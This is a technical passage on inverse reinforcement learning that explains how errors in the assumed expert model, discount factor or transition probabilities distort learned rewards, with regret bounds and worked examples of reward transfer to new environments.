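Small errors in the observed policy can reverse the learned order. If we multiply the machine's rewards by 0.001, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 acts almost at random and repairs a broken machine 50.07% of the time. If we also reverse the sign of every reward, the expert repairs it 49.88% of the time. In both cases, the expert runs the machine fast just over 50% of the time. An error of 0.2 percentage points can therefore make a learner mistake a reward for its opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model of behaviour can rule out this mistake, however small the error.

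This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the rewards are so small that even the worst policy has a regret of only 0.002. STARC distances ignore scale, so they don't reflect how small the regret is.

Requiring the reward's entries to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can make them large without widening the gap between the highest and lowest J. The restriction has to apply to the gap itself. If the gap has both a lower and an upper limit, rewards that order policies in clearly different ways produce Boltzmann policies that differ by at least some fixed amount. A sufficiently small error in the observed policy then causes only a small error in the order.

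A wrong discount factor can lead to the wrong policy even when the gap is large. Suppose an agent can travel from a start to a goal directly or through a halfway point. We add 900 to the reward for reaching the halfway point and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the next step. With γ = 0.9, the changes cancel, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so an expert with this discount factor behaves the same way before and after the change. With γ = 0.89, the detour gains 10, which may be enough to make it the better route.

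A learner that assumes γ = 0.89 sees the same behaviour in both cases and so learns the same reward. That reward can't be close to both true rewards if they conflict at 0.89. If the true rewards are 1 apart, the learned reward must be at least 0.5 from one of them. Skalse and Abate use this argument to prove that, when the agent's actions affect what happens next, even a slightly wrong discount factor means none of the three standard models can guarantee an error below 0.5. The same is true if the learner has the wrong transition probabilities. This is a problem because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

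The theorem allows any reward, including ones with very large entries. If the potential at the halfway point were at most 10 instead of 1,000, the same error in γ would change the detour's value by at most 0.1. In the operator example, small mistakes about the expert do little harm because the operator already knows everything about the reward except the repair cost. If the expert's discount factor were 0.55 instead of 0.9, a repair would have to cost at least 4.27, and the slow policy's regret would be at most 0.29.

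### What survives if the true reward is near the set

Suppose a policy π has a regret of at most ρ under every reward in the set, and the true reward R\* differs from some member R by at most ε in each entry. As the earlier bound on the largest difference between entries showed, any policy's J changes by at most ε/(1 − γ) between the two rewards. Therefore

max J_R\* − J_R\*(π) ≤ [max J_R + ε/(1 − γ)] − [J_R(π) − ε/(1 − γ)] ≤ ρ + 2ε/(1 − γ).

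The regret guarantee weakens by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A maximin guarantee weakens by at most half that, because it doesn't involve the best attainable J.

For the operator, the true repair cost is 2 and the nearest cost in the set is 5, so ε = 3 and the bound allows a regret of 12. We can get a much tighter bound because only one entry is wrong. The slow policy never repairs the machine, and "fast, then repair" has a repair occupancy of 0.4. The error can therefore change the difference between their returns by at most 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which equals the regret.

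The bound can also apply when the true reward is far from every member of the set entry by entry. It still holds if shaping or S'-redistribution brings the true reward within ε of a member, because these changes don't affect regret.

A credible value for ε is hard to find. Data from the same expert can't provide one if rewards in the wrong set already fit perfectly. A designer could estimate the error on tasks with known rewards, but would have to assume that people make similar mistakes on the real task.

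Another approach is to bound the loss in return directly. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who maximise J plus an entropy bonus. If the expert departs from this model, the paper's guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to the expert's own shortfall. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's results, because a learned policy can earn nearly as much as the expert's even if the learned reward poorly describes what the expert wants.

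### Wide sets and narrow sets

The designer can enlarge the set in advance and choose a policy for the larger set instead of accepting a weaker guarantee. For example, the operator could allow the expert to fall short of the best attainable J by up to t. If a repair can't cost more than 6, the minimax-regret policy then chooses once, at the start, between running the machine fast, with repairs, and running it slowly.

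| Allowed shortfall t | Repair costs in the set | Probability of running fast | Guaranteed regret | Regret if a repair costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 4 to 6 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 3 to 6 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.4 |
| 1.2 | 2 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0 to 6 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.2 |

The narrowest set gives the worst result, even though its guarantee is the best. Wider sets improve the result even when they still exclude the true cost, because they make the operator hedge in the right direction. But if a repair really costs 6, an operator who hedges loses the full guaranteed amount, whereas the narrowest set would have led to no loss.

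How wide to make the set depends on which mistake would be worse. A set that is too wide makes the guarantee useless, but one that leaves out the true reward makes it false, and the designer gets no warning. When little is known about the expert, it seems sensible to widen the set only in the directions where a mistake would change the chosen policy.

### Rewards that agree only in the original environment

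Even a set that contains the true reward can mislead a designer who moves the agent to a new environment. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One candidate reward gives 1 in both cases, and another gives 11 for the first state and −9 for the second. Both average 1, so they differ only by S'-redistribution, and the designer can safely ignore the difference. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9 in the new environment, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 0.1 × 11 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.

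If the agent can also choose a safe action worth 0, the risky action is better under both candidate rewards in the original environment, so the minimax regret is zero. In the new environment, the risky action is better under only one of them. The minimax-regret policy then takes the risky action with probability 1/8, and its regret can be as high as 0.875.

Skalse and colleagues proved that such disagreements can be as large as we like. For any two environments, we can choose any target average reward for each state and action whose transition probabilities differ between them. Whatever the true reward R₁, some S'-redistribution of it keeps all of R₁'s averages in the first environment but has the target averages in the second. A learner that can't detect S'-redistribution therefore learns nothing about the average rewards of those actions in the new environment.

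The proof solves two equations for each state and action. With two possible next states, let the probability of the first be p in the old environment and q in the new one. The rewards x and y must satisfy

px + (1 − p)y = m and qx + (1 − q)y = ℓ,

where m is the old average and ℓ is the target. Whenever p ≠ q, the solution has x − y = (m − ℓ)/(p − q). In the example, this is 8/0.4 = 20, the difference between 11 and −9. With more next states there are more unknowns, but two different probability distributions still give two independent equations, so a solution always exists.

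This result applies to all three standard expert models, because the experts care only about average rewards. Skalse and Abate give an example on a grid whose edges wrap around. On a slippery grid, an agent that chooses right moves straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal movement to the right, with the opposite values on the left. Both average 1 for choosing right, −1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing up or down. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent should move right under the first reward but left under the second.

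A designer can meet this problem when moving an agent from a simulation to the real world, even if the simulation is nearly accurate. A small change in the probabilities causes a large disagreement only if the rewards for different next states are far apart. Suppose all reward entries lie within a range of width W, and the change moves at most a share δ of each action's probability to other next states. Each action's average reward then changes by at most Wδ, so two rewards whose averages agreed before now differ by at most 2Wδ. Optimising one when the other is true loses at most 4Wδ/(1 − γ). For W = 1, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.4, while returns can span a range of 10.

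Noisy comparisons of trajectories avoid much of the problem, because they can show that one outcome of the risky action is worth 20 more than the other. But they can't show the reward for a transition that never occurred in training.

### Which equivalences carry over

Whether a difference between two rewards remains harmless depends on what changes in the environment.

| Difference between the rewards | New transition probabilities | New discount factor | New starting distribution |
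|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | harmless | harmless | harmless |
| Potential shaping | harmless | can matter | harmless |
| S'-redistribution | can matter where they differ | harmless | harmless |
| Other changes that preserve optimal policies | can matter | can matter | harmless |

Shaping carries over to new transition probabilities because the potentials cancel along every trajectory, whatever its probability. But they cancel only with the original discount factor, as the detour example showed.

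Rewards that share only their optimal policies are less reliable. The earlier example gave 5 for running fast, 0 for repairing and 1 for the other two actions. Suppose a new machine always breaks when the operator runs it fast. "Fast, then repair" is still the best policy under the constructed reward, but under the original reward its J is 5.33, which is lower than the J of 6 for running slowly.

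### What restricting the reward buys

The impossibility theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, S'-redistribution can't change it. Someone who knows the expected return of every action in every state can then calculate the reward exactly, as Skalse and colleagues note, and use it in any environment.

Demonstrations give less information than those returns, so the restriction alone doesn't guarantee transfer. The learner may learn the averages of the earlier shaped reward (2 for running fast, 1 for running slowly, 0 for repairing and −2 for waiting), which fit the expert on the original machine. On the machine that always breaks, these averages make "fast, then repair" look best, with a J of 2.67 compared with 2 for running slowly. Choosing it gives a true regret of 0.67.

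This is consistent with the claim that shaping carries over, because the proper shaped reward depends on the next state. It gives 3 for a fast step that leaves the machine working and 1 for a step that breaks it. On the new machine, a fast step would always earn 1, so running slowly would correctly come out best. The four averages, by contrast, have the old breakdown probability built into them.

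A stronger restriction lets the reward depend only on the state. On the original machine, a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β would then reveal the reward up to an added constant. But the machine's true reward differs between running fast and running slowly, so this restriction excludes the true reward.

Suppose the recordings stop at the first breakdown, and the learner sees only that the expert runs the machine fast 65% of the time. If the learner assumes that both speeds earn the same reward, it can only conclude that the expert wants the machine to break. It would then choose "fast, then wait", the worst policy under the true reward. Recordings of repairs would reveal the error, because no reward that depends only on the state can explain why the expert breaks the machine and then repairs it.

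Demonstrations in several environments are a safer way to reduce the ambiguity. The designer may not need to identify the whole reward, since a survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites a proof that linearly independent transition matrices are enough for transfer without full identification.

Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each batch of demonstrations, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions. The learner first tries each available environment in turn, then concentrates on those that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n batches, the largest regret across the available environments, including the entropy bonus, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the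 alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. In a new environment, the regret shrinks at the same rate only down to a limit, because performance there may depend on parts of the reward that the available environments could not reveal.
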